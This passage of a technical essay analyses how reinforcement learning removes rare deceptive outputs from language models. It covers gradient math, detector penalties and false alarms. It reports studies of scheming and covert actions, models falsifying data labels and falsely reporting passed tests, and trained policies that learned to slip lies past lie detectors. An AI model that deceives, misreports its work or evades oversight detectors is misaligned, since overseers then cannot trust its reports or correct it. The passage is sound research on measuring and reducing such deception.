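Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single logit, for 150 steps with groups of eight. The starting success rates came from a real collection of mathematics problems. The share of uniform groups rose toward one as the policy's success rates improved, and stayed close to the predicted share throughout. On the hardest quarter of the prompts, the average success rate reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but drew 3.5 times as many outputs.

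The simulation also shows the effect of finite group size. In the large-group theory, 24.7% of GRPO's total gradient comes from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 13.9% for Dr. GRPO. Most of this difference disappeared in the simulation with groups of eight, where the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

In the real data behind this simulation, a model solved 7.2% of the problems on every one of 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick assume that no group of attempts at these problems, however large, will contain a failure. That simplification is reasonable for studying reasoning, but it would leave out every lie discussed here.

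*DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training. Dynamic sampling raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, but that score measures performance on problems the model still often failed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between normalization variants in a billion-parameter model, but that model also made many errors.

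### What the KL penalty does when advantages vanish

Fatemi and colleagues attribute the stall to the KL penalty, which remains active when every advantage is zero. The penalty's effect on a rare lie depends on how the trainer computes it. With groups of eight, an exact penalty gives the floor derived earlier, with √7 in place of the reward gap. If the reference model lies 1% of the time and λ is 0.2, the floor drops from about one lie in 14,700 answers to about one in 55 million.

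With very large groups and an exact penalty, the push from the reward shrinks only as √p, so it outweighs the penalty when lies are rare. This fits a result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which treats GRPO as a map from one success rate to the next. A success rate of 1 is almost always a fixed point of that map, although there may be others.

In practice, implementations usually estimate the penalty from sampled tokens. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, give the gradient of the common estimator: one minus the ratio of the reference probability to the current probability, times the gradient of the log-probability. If the current policy lies 0.01% of the time, the ratio for a lie is 100. With λ = 0.2, the penalty then pushes a sampled lie *up* with a weight of 19.8, while the advantage pushes it down with a weight of 2.65. On average,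 the two balance where

$$p=\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{G-1}+\lambda}\approx0.07\%$$

This is ten times the floor that the exact penalty leaves without group normalization. *DAPO* and Liu, Chen and colleagues omit the KL penalty, so their recipes have no such floor.

### When reward also varies for other reasons

Most graders reward more than honesty. Suppose the quality of answers adds variation with a standard deviation of σ, independent of honesty. In a very large group, the push on the lie's logit is then about

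$$\frac{p(1-p)\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+p(1-p)\Delta^2}}$$

When lies are common, the second term in the square root dominates and the arcsine result holds. When they are rare, the denominator is close to σ, so the push is about pΔ/σ, which is linear in p even for an infinitely large group. With σ = 0.3 and Δ = 1, the transition between these cases is at a lie probability of about 10%. Below that, normalization multiplies the unnormalized push by a roughly constant factor of 3.3.

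The size of the reward gap also matters again. With Δ = 1 and σ = 0.3, a lone lie in a group of eight has an average advantage of about −2.1, close to the original −2.65. With Δ = 0.1, the average is about −0.3. If quality is normally distributed, the lie then scores above its group's mean nearly four times in ten, and in those cases GRPO makes it more likely. GRPO still discourages lying on average, but each sampled lie provides much less information.

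GRPO rescales rewards to the same spread in every group where they differ, so a group of honest answers that vary slightly in quality can push the model as strongly as a group that contains a lie. If seven honest answers get a reward of 1 and an eighth gets 0.99 for slightly awkward wording, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone lie gets. At p = 0.01%, nearly all groups contain no lie.

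Yao and colleagues analyze this kind of interference for the KL penalty. Adding the penalty to the reward before normalization changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the objective. They recommend computing the advantage from the original reward and adding the penalty afterward. The same separation would work for honesty. If a trainer normalized an honesty score on its own, a lone lie would get its full −2.65 however much quality varied, though the scaling for small p would still be linear.

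### Clipping

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) often take several gradient steps on one set of samples. To keep the policy close to the one that produced the samples, they clip the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token with a negative advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once this ratio falls below 0.8, and a token with a positive advantage stops once it exceeds 1.2.

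For a sampled lie that depends on one token, the lower clipping limit stops the push once the token's probability has fallen by about 20%, for example from 0.01% to 0.008%. If every sampling round stopped there, a tenfold reduction would take at least eleven rounds that contain the lie. A single large step can overshoot the limit, because clipping only blocks later steps. It does not affect the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. Clipping can therefore discard part of the penalty for a sampled lie, but it adds no penalty for lies that were not sampled.

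The upper limit matters little for a dominant honest answer, because a token at 99.99% can't rise by 20%. The limit does hold back rare tokens that training encourages. *DAPO* gives the example of a token at 1%, which can rise only to 1.2%, and therefore raises the upper setting to 0.28. It leaves the lower setting at 0.2 because loosening that limit would drive unlikely tokens toward zero and narrow what the model samples. A trainer who wants to eliminate rare lies would welcome that effect on the tokens in those lies, but it would also apply to unusual honest tokens.

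### Adam and other rescaling of whole batches

Most trainers use an adaptive optimizer instead of applying the gradient directly. *DAPO*, for example, used AdamW, a version of Adam. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying all gradients by 100 therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged.

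In a tabular policy, Adam's normalization could nearly remove the effect. With exact gradients that shrink slowly, each logit would move by about η per update however small p was, and the probability of lying would fall exponentially. Sampling weakens this result. If a lie appears in a fraction q of the updates, the average gradient on its logit is proportional to q and the root-mean-square gradient to √q, so the logit moves by about η√q per update. This scaling holds only while lies recur within Adam's averaging window, which is about a thousand updates at the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. When lies are much further apart, each one moves its logit by a total of about 32η, so the average push is again proportional to the lie's frequency.

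A language model has no separate parameter for each lie, so rare lies and ordinary answers affect the same parameters. Suppose ordinary answers contribute 0.01 to a parameter's average gradient and a rare lie contributes 0.000001. Adam divides both by the same number, so the lie still accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the step. Raising the learning rate also scales both contributions by the same factor, as does normalizing advantages over the whole batch, which Liu, Chen and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. GRPO can shift weight between prompts only because it uses a different divisor for each one.

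Adam's rescaling matters more late in training, when the gradients from ordinary answers have shrunk. It then enlarges the remaining gradient, including both the push against the rare lie and the sampling noise from every other answer.

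## From separate logits to language models

The rates so far apply when every answer has its own logit. A language model has logits only for the next token, and they all depend on the same parameters. Generating answers token by token multiplies the rate at which a rare lie disappears by a modest factor. Sharing parameters can change that rate much more, and can either speed it up or slow it down.

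### A lie is a set of texts

The coding assistant that claims its tests passed after the test program crashed can word this claim in thousands of ways and put it in thousands of different reports. The lie probability p is the total probability of all texts that make the claim. Training changes this total indirectly, by changing the logits of single tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written.

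Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, derive the expected push on one of these logits as a step in a proof. For a token y that could follow a context c, the push is

$$\pi(c)\;\pi(y\mid c)\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid c,y]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]\Big)$$

The first factor is the probability that the policy reaches the context, and the second is the probability that it then chooses the token. The bracket is how much the token changes the expected reward. Logits get no push in contexts that the policy never reaches, and on average they get none for tokens that don't affect the reward. When the policy samples a lie, REINFORCE penalizes every token in the sample, including the true sentences before the false one, but over many samples the penalties cancel out for tokens that don't affect the reward.

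Suppose one report in a hundred starts to summarize the test results without mentioning the crash, and one in a hundred of those goes on to claim success. Then p is 0.01%. With Δ = 1, the push on the false token is 0.01 × 0.01 × (0 − 0.99), or about −0.0001. The push on the earlier choice to leave out the crash is 0.01 × (0.99 − 0.9999), also about −0.0001. A single choice with a probability of 0.01% would get about the same push, but here two choices each get it, so p falls nearly twice as fast as it would with a single choice.

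More generally, suppose a lie takes several choices between two options, and the policy makes them with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. With separate logits in every context, p falls at the rate

$$\dot p=-2\Delta\,p^2\sum_i(1-q_i)^2$$

Tokens that the preceding text nearly determines have a q close to 1 and add almost nothing to the sum. A false report of 200 tokens may contain only two or three places where a different token was likely, so the sum is small and does not offset the factor p².

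*LongRLVR* (2026) finds the same structure in a model that must select useful passages from a long document. The gradient on a passage's logit equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance of selecting it, times the difference in expected reward between selecting it and leaving it out. If a passage helps only in combination with others, the gradient also shrinks as the model becomes less likely to select those others. GRPO without clipping has the same limit.

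A policy with separate logits for every context would learn almost nothing from long answers. A 300-token report hardly ever occurs twice, so penalizing a false claim at its end would lower a logit that the policy is unlikely to use again. Training works on language models because an update in one context also changes the logits in others.

### What sharing parameters does

Let g(a) be the gradient of log π(a) with respect to all the parameters, which Williams called the eligibility. A sampled output a with advantage A changes the parameters by ηA g(a). To first order, the log-probability of any other output b then changes by

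$$\Delta\log\pi(b)\approx\eta\,A(a)\;g(b)\cdot g(a)$$

The dot product measures how much the two gradients overlap. A penalty for a also makes b less likely if the dot product is positive, and more likely if it is negative. The error in this approximation is proportional to η², so it is small at the learning rates used to train language models.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives the token-level version of this formula for reinforcement learning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the supervised version, which it credits to Ren and Sutherland, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the supervised version to responses of many tokens. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, to first order, learning one example changes a second as much as learning the second would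 change the first.

If a hundred differently worded lies have nearly the same gradient, training affects them almost as if they were a single lie with their combined probability. This removes the slowdown that spreading probability over many wordings causes in a tabular policy.

Sharing parameters can reverse the push on an output's probability only if there is a third possible output or a second prompt. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the gradient of the log-probability, g, is always zero. With one prompt and two possible outputs, the two gradients therefore point in opposite directions, and any update that lowers one output's probability raises the other's.

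The following example has two prompts. On the first, the test program has crashed, and the assistant falsely reports success with probability 0.01%. Training also includes a second prompt, on which the assistant makes an error with probability q = 20%. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two log-odds of error, and let both gradients have the same length as in the tabular case. With η = Δ = 1, each expected update changes the log-odds of the rare lie by

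$$-2\,\big[\,p(1-p)+\rho\,q(1-q)\,\big]$$

In a tabular policy, ρ is zero, so only the first term remains, but in a network the second term can be far larger than the first. At the start, p(1 − p) is 0.0001, while q(1 − q) is 0.16.

**Sharing that speeds removal.** On the second prompt, the test program has timed out and the assistant falsely reports success. Suppose ρ = 0.5, since the two lies are alike. The penalty for the common lie then pushes the rare lie down 800 times as hard as the rare lie's own penalty does.

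Suppose ρ = −0.5. On the second prompt, the tests really did pass, but the assistant wrongly reports a failure 20% of the time, so training makes reports of success more likely there. If the network barely distinguishes the two situations, this training also makes the false report of success after a crash more likely, which reverses its removal.

| Overlap ρ | Rare lie at the start | After 500 updates | After 9,500 updates |
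|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate logits) | 0.01% | 0.0091% | 0.0034% |
| +0.5 | 0.01% | 0.00063% | 0.00014% |
| −0.5 | 0.01% | 0.082% | 0.01% |

With the positive overlap, the rare lie becomes 16 times rarer in 500 updates. The help then fades because the common lie is also becoming rare. With the negative overlap, the rare lie first becomes more than eight times as common, peaking at about 0.085%. It then declines, eventually about half as fast as with separate logits, and returns to its starting point only after 9,500 updates. The average reward over the two prompts rises throughout because the gain on the second prompt outweighs the loss on the first, so a trainer who watches only the reward curve would see steady improvement.

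These figures assume that the overlap stays constant. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned.

Tomihari's analysis makes the reversal plausible. One part of the overlap between two contexts depends on their feature vectors, from which the model's last layer computes the logits. Between vectors from different samples, Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. The lowest value was 0.04. If these similarities are never negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token's log-probability more than any other token's, whatever the context. Rewarding "passed" when it is true would therefore also favor it after a crash, and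 penalizing it when it is false would also discourage it when it is true.

The rest of the overlap depends on how the parameters below the last layer shape the features, and this part can separate contexts that call for different answers. Feature similarity alone therefore doesn't determine the total overlap, and the 0.5 in the example is only an illustration.

### A bound that holds for any network

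In their main theorem, Razin and colleagues make no assumption about which parameters the outputs share. The theorem covers any network that turns logits into next-token probabilities with the softmax function. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward on one input x satisfies

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

L is the maximum output length in tokens, γ is the most the logits in any context can move per unit change in the parameters, and STD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs on that input.

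The proof splits the outputs at a threshold c.

1. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of outputs whose rewards differ from the average by more than c to STD²/c². These outputs contribute at most 4Lγ STD²/c² to the gradient.
2. The rewards of all other outputs lie within c of the average, so these outputs contribute at most 2Lγc.
3. Setting c to STD^(2/3) turns the two limits into 4Lγ and 2Lγ times STD^(2/3), which add up to the bound.

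In the running example, the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)), which is about √p for Δ = 1, so the bound is proportional to p^(1/3). Making the lie a thousand times rarer therefore lowers the bound only tenfold, which is much looser than the tabular rate. For a tabular policy with one-token answers, where L and γ both equal 1, the bound at p = 0.01% is 0.28. The actual gradient has length 0.00014, about 2,000 times smaller.

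A tighter bound follows from the same ingredients. With the average reward as the baseline, one sampled output can contribute at most 2Lγ times the size of its advantage. With one honest reward and one lower reward for lying, the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p)Δ. The gradient's length is therefore at most

$$4\,L\,\gamma\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The factor p thus carries over from the tabular policy to any network of this kind. Its effect would disappear only if γ grew as fast as p shrank.

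The theorem also covers policies whose outputs vary widely. Earlier results on vanishing gradients concerned policies that almost always give the same output. Razin and colleagues consider those results barely relevant to language models, which rarely behave that way. Their theorem depends instead on how much the rewards vary. An assistant may write a different report every time, but if nearly all its reports are honest and earn the same reward, the gradient is still small.

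The bound applies only to the gradient from that one input. In the example with two prompts, nearly all the push on the rare lie came from the other prompt, which the theorem does not cover. For a language model, the p² law therefore predicts only the effect of the lie's own penalty. Updates from other prompts can add to that effect or counteract it.

### Experiments on inputs with uniformly low rewards

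Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the opposite problem, inputs on which nearly every output earns about the same *low* reward. They used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with GPT-2 and T5-base, both small models by 2023 standards. To estimate the spread of rewards, they drew ten outputs for each of 5,000 training inputs per dataset. They then trained the models with PPO and, for comparison, with supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of example answers.

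Three of the seven datasets contained many inputs with almost no spread and a low average reward. Two of these were NarrativeQA, where the models had to answer questions about a passage, and ToTTo, where they had to describe a table in one sentence. The untrained models often just continued the input text. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on such inputs less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial spread and the later change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets where such inputs were more common.

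Poor exploration could explain these results, since a model can't learn from a good answer it never samples. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among the original ones. They used a simple multilayer network on handwritten digits, a ResNet on small photographs and a small BERT model on sentence pairs.

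In all three tasks, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with the exact gradient and the Adam optimizer, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward. Reinforcement learning also stalled in a variant that started with a fairly high expected reward. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to make the right label the most likely grows at least as fast as 1/STD² with reinforcement learning, but no faster than ln(1/STD) with supervised fine-tuning.

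Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning was also the only remedy that worked on GRUE. It raised the final training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54, while higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus did not improve it. With only 40% of the usual supervised steps and 1% of the labeled inputs, the models still reached 96% of the reward they reached after the full supervised phase.

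This remedy doesn't work for a rare lie, because training on a written honest answer pushes the lie's logit down by the lie's current probability, p. That push is nearly 1 when the policy lies 99.99% of the time, compared with 0.0001 for the policy gradient, but both pushes are about 0.0001 when it lies 0.01% of the time. Another honest example therefore barely changes a policy that is already almost always honest. A rare lie calls for training on the lie itself, for instance with the method of *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which deliberately searches for bad outputs.

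### What later work confirmed and revised

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn the bound on the gradient into a bound on training time. A small gradient alone doesn't guarantee slow training, because the gradient might grow quickly after the first few steps. They rule this out by proving that the higher derivatives are also small. For any policy that writes token by token with softmax probabilities, the time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3.

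The variance in this theorem is averaged over all the training prompts, whereas the 2023 theorem considered one input at a time. Prompts whose rewards vary widely can therefore keep training fast even on a prompt whose rewards barely vary. This is how the common lie helped to remove the rare one in the example above. The theorem also concerns gains of a fixed size. On a prompt where the policy lies once in 10,000 answers, it can gain only 0.0001 of a point, so the theorem mainly applies to prompts with low rewards.

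The 2025 paper also shows that an update with the right sign can still be too weak. A reward model is perfectly accurate, in the usual sense, if it ranks every better answer above every worse one. For a tabular policy, Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, because the accurate model may give nearly equal scores to the answers the policy produces. In experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward because the substitute separated the answers more clearly.

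The problem persists in GRPO. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) again finds the factor √(p(1 − p)) in the length of GRPO's gradient. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged 16,882 steps of a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. In 58.8% of the steps, every answer in the group had the same reward, and this share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. These figures include both groups that were all right and groups that were all wrong, so they don't show how many prompts were nearly solved.

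### Deception rates before and after training

Developers have published some rates of deceptive behavior that remained after training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) reported a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The study counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against such behavior before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training tasks.

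| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The 1/t law would produce a steep fall followed by a low remaining rate. For o3, the average number of runs per covert action rose from about 8 to 250. If this number grew by the same amount in each equal round of training, a second round would raise it to about 490, a rate of 0.2%. If the odds of a covert action instead fell by the same factor in each round, as under natural policy gradient, the second round would bring the rate to about 0.01%. The two existing measurements fit both laws, but a third after further training could distinguish them.

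The last row of the table is evidence against rarity as a general explanation. When one conversation in seven is deceptive, training has plenty of examples to penalize, so something else must have kept the rate that high. OpenAI says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller in that case, and that the models' awareness of being tested may be a factor. Explicit reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely, and the training made such reasoning more common. The true rates outside tests may therefore be higher than 0.4% and 0.3%.

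A low remaining rate could have other causes. The grader may have missed some deception during training, or the penalty may have been small compared with the reward for finishing the task. A KL penalty can also keep the rate from falling to zero. And because the test environments differed from the training tasks by design, the result depended on how well training generalized to them, which the tabular theory doesn't describe.

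OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Apollo Research gave a near-final version of the model a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. A test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsification by Astra. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate under that prompt is about 0.015%.

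The comparison is between two different models, so it can't show what reinforcement learning did to either of them. OpenAI attributes Astra's better conduct to changes throughout its training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra also reasoned about being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

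To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers could train several copies of one model to tell the same lie at different rates, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%. They would then train each copy with the same reinforcement learning setup, using the same prompts and a grader that catches every lie, and measure what share of its probability the lie loses per update. If the tabular law holds for language models, that share will be about ten times smaller for each tenfold drop in the starting rate. If shared parameters dominate, the share will depend much more on which other errors the model is unlearning at the same time.

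## Penalties that apply only when a lie is caught

The calculations so far assumed a grader that recognizes every lie. Real graders miss some, and a lie that passes can earn more than the truth. A user may, for instance, rate a report that all tests passed above an honest report of a crash. Let the detection rate d be the chance that the grader recognizes a lie when the policy tells one. Compared with an honest answer, an uncaught lie gains g and a caught lie loses F. The expected reward gap is then

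$$\Delta=dF-(1-d)g$$

Training discourages lying only if this is positive, which requires

$$d>\frac{g}{F+g}$$

With g = 0.2 and F = 1, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

| Detection rate d | Reward gap Δ | Effect on lying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.08 | reinforces it |
| 16.7% | 0 | none |
| 20% | 0.04 | discourages it slightly |
| 50% | 0.4 | discourages it |
| 100% | 1 | discourages it as strongly as in the earlier examples |

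### A wrong sign and a weak signal

The expected push on the lie's logit is still −p(1 − p)Δ, so the effects of imperfect detection and rarity multiply. A batch of N outputs contains Npd caught lies on average. For N = 4,096, p = 0.01% and d = 50%, the average is about 0.2 caught lies per batch, and about four batches in five contain none.

Low detection and rarity cause different failures. If the detection probability d is below the threshold, training favors lying on average, and sampling more lies reinforces it faster. If d is above the threshold but the probability of lying p is tiny, training discourages lying, but slowly, so a larger sample helps only here.

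When lies are rare, it is hard to notice that training is making them more common. With η = 1 and d = 10%, a policy that lies in 1% of its answers reaches 50% after about 680 updates, but one that starts at 0.01% needs about 63,000. After 10,000 updates, the second policy still lies in only 0.012% of its answers. With d = 50%, its rate would have fallen to 0.0056%. A developer would need a few hundred thousand answers, with every lie correctly labeled, to reliably tell 0.012% from 0.0056%.

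When the detection rate d is just above the threshold, single lies also give a misleading signal, because most are rewarded even though lying loses reward on average. At d = 20%, about four lies in five go uncaught and earn an extra 0.2, while the rest are caught and lose 1. The expected push against lying equals its standard deviation only after about 145 sampled lies, compared with one under perfect detection. At p = 0.01%, sampling 145 lies takes about 1.5 million outputs.

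### What an average detection rate hides

A grader rarely catches all kinds of lie equally often. Suppose a coding assistant sees two equally common prompts. On the first, it sometimes lies about test results, and the grader catches 90% of these lies by rerunning the tests. On the second, it sometimes claims to have read a design document it never opened, and the grader catches only 5% of these lies. With g = 0.2 and F = 1, the reward gap is 0.88 on the first prompt and −0.14 on the second.

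If the assistant initially lies in 10% of its answers to the testing prompt and 1% of its answers to the reading prompt, the grader catches 82% of all lies, far above the 17% threshold. The table tracks a tabular policy with η = 1.

| Updates on each prompt | Lies about tests | Lies about reading | Lies per 10,000 answers | Caught lies per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 550 | 453 |
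| 100 | 0.56% | 1.4% | 97 | 28 |
| 200 | 0.28% | 2.2% | 124 | 18 |
| 300 | 0.19% | 5.2% | 267 | 21 |
| 350 | 0.16% | 13% | 669 | 40 |

The developer sees only the last column. In the first 200 updates, the number of caught lies falls by 96% while lies about reading more than double. By update 350, the assistant lies more often than it did at the start, but the grader catches less than a tenth as many lies as it did then.

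If both lies were possible answers to one prompt, the growth would start later. Penalties for the easily detected lie raise the honest answer's logit, which also lowers the other lie's probability. The hard-to-detect lie starts to grow once the easily detected one is less than about a third as common.

Developers therefore need a detection rate for each kind of lie, including kinds that were not in the detector's training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores each detector on up to three such kinds. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that a detector validated on models that were instructed to lie may not work on models that learned to lie through fine-tuning. The paper tested four detectors on instructed lies from 31 open models, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. This trend is encouraging, but it was measured on instructed lies, which are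 the easiest kind to collect.

### A study of training with lie detectors

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with rewards of this form. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains several facts for an AI assistant, some awkward, followed by a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if the earlier conversation directly contradicts it.

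The experiment proceeded in four steps.

1. The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. It was a simple classifier (logistic regression) that read the activations in the model's middle layer. They varied its alarm threshold to obtain different detection rates.
2. They simulated two graders. An expensive one saw only flagged answers and preferred the truth, while a cheap one saw the rest and preferred lies. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.
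3. These values determined which answer of each pair the simulated graders chose. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie the paper gives 5%, although its formula yields 12%.
4. They trained models on the resulting choices with one of two algorithms. GRPO used a reward model trained on the choices to score newly generated answers, in groups of eight. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learned from the fixed pairs without generating anything.

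Most runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions before this training. GPT-4o judged the final answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

In this setup g = 1 and F = 2, so the threshold is one third. The table shows three of the trained policies, with the reward gap that the average detection rate implies.

| Algorithm | Detection rate | Implied reward gap | Deceptive answers after training |
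|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.71 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 1.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 1.46 | 15% |

The policy in the first row lied far more than the original model, although lying lost reward on average. With GRPO, most answers were deceptive whenever the detection rate was below about 70%, twice the threshold. These policies evaded detection by keeping almost all their lies below the alarm threshold used in training. The average gap holds only while the detector keeps catching a policy's lies at the same rate, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge in their own calculation of expected reward. A lie that the detector always misses has a gap of −1, however many other lies the detector catches.

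Even at a detection rate of 95%, an undetected lie was worth more than the truth, but GRPO produced a mostly honest policy. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn to score them highly. In support of this explanation, when the reward model had access to the exact reward values, the policy became honest only at a detection rate of about 75%, instead of 60%. If the explanation is right, the rarity of undetected lies helped keep the policy honest, since training was also slow to reinforce lies that were seldom rewarded. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this accounts for the whole effect, because deception rose from about 25% to 90% while the reward model's ability to recognize undetected lies improved much less.

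With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO does not generate answers during training, so there is little opportunity for it to find lies that go undetected. With GRPO and a detection rate of about 70%, a strong KL penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. They used a variant of GRPO and kept every policy about equally close to its reference model. At a detection rate of 99%, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. These figures use a stricter alarm threshold than training did, so they may include some lies that the training detector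 would have flagged. Part of the improvement came from the larger reference models lying less before reinforcement learning began.

Both studies deal with common lies, so they are evidence about whether the incentive favors or discourages lying. A lie rate of 8% or 14% is far above the rates at which rarity becomes the main obstacle to training against a behavior.

### Larger penalties and false alarms

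The obvious remedy for a low detection rate is a larger penalty. For the lie about reading, with d = 5% and g = 0.2, any F above 3.8 makes the reward gap positive. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) provides some evidence that this can work. It trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat by hardcoding the expected test results. A large enough detector penalty, combined with a strong enough KL penalty, reliably produced honest policies.

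However, detectors also flag honest answers. If a false alarm occurs with probability f and costs the same F, honesty loses fF on average and the reward gap becomes

$$\Delta=(d-f)F-(1-d)g$$

At a detection rate of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 1% raises the required penalty from 3.8 to 4.75, and a false-alarm rate of 4% raises it to 19. If the false-alarm rate is as high as the detection rate, no penalty is large enough, because the detector flags honest answers as often as lies.

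False alarms do less damage when detection is good. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a variant of their method that penalizes every flagged answer without sending it to a more careful grader. In one setting, the detector caught 99% of lies but also flagged up to about half of the truthful answers, and the final policies were no more deceptive than under the standard method. This is consistent with the formula, which still gives a reward gap of 0.97 when g = 1 and F = 2. However, in preliminary runs of the same variant, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms became frequent.

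The false-alarm rate can increase sharply when the detector is used on unfamiliar text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on one dataset and applied them to another. For Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. In another test, they trained the detector on other models' answers and applied it to the trained model's own answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, at high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

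When lies are rare, nearly all penalties fall on honest answers. Suppose 0.01% of outputs are lies (p), and the detector catches 90% of lies (d) and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers (f). A batch of 4,096 outputs then contains about 41 false alarms and 0.37 caught lies. If every honest answer were equally likely to be flagged, the false alarms would mostly add noise. But suppose the detector flags 3% of honest admissions of failure and 1% of other honest answers. With a penalty of 10 (F), the average reward for an admission is 0.2 lower than it would be at the 1% rate. Admissions are far more common than lies, so training pushes against them far more strongly than it pushes against lying.

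A larger penalty also makes training less steady. At d = 5%, most of the incentive comes from the one lie in twenty that is caught. The expected push equals its standard deviation after about 8,400 sampled lies at F = 4 and 52 at F = 10. However large F becomes, the number never drops below 20, the average number of lies per caught lie.

Some training recipes cancel part of the increase in the penalty. If a trainer clips rewards so that no answer can score more than 1 below an honest one, a penalty of 10 is reduced to 1, and the lie about reading again earns more reward on average than honesty.

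Group normalization changes how often a lie must be caught for training to discourage it. In a group of eight with one lie and seven equally rewarded honest answers, GRPO gives a caught lie an advantage of −2.65 and an uncaught lie an advantage of +2.65, whatever the values of F and g. GRPO therefore discourages a rare lie only if the grader catches it more than half the time. At a detection rate of 30%, with g = 0.2 and F = 1, the plain policy gradient discourages lying, but GRPO reinforces it.

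Differences in answer quality soften this result. If quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the small gain from an uncaught lie gives an average advantage of only about 0.6, and the threshold drops to about 22%. Raising F from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold only to about 18%, because a caught lie in a group of eight can't receive an advantage below −2.65. Without normalization, the same change would lower the threshold from 17% to 2%.

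### Announced penalties and sampled penalties

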